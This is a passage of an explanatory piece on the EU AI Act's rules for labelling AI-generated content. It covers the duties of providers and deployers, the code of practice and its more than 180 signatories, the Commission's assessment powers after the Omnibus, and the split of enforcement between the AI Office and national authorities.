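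- Providers, which develop generative AI systems, must put machine-readable marks in audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them.
- Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must clearly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest if no person has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

The Commission opened this code for signature before deciding whether it was adequate, much as it had asked model developers to sign early in 2025. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance only after a favourable assessment. The Commission said in guidance for companies that it and the AI Board would judge whether following the code was enough to meet the Act's transparency duties. That guidance describes the original rules, under which the Commission could also approve the code by implementing act.

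The Omnibus also removed that option for the labelling code. The Commission now assesses the code after considering the Board's opinion, and can impose common rules if it finds the code inadequate. This power has no date attached, unlike the equivalent power over the code for general-purpose AI, so the Commission can more credibly threaten to replace the code if it works badly.

On 30 July 2026 the Commission published a first list of more than 180 signatories to the code on labelling AI-generated content, including OpenAI. That is over eight times as many as the code for general-purpose AI has, but the difference is weak evidence of which code companies prefer. The general-purpose AI code is relevant only to developers of such models, whereas the labelling rules also apply to the far larger number of organisations that use AI to produce content.

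The labelling rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Enforcement is more divided than for general-purpose models. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact.
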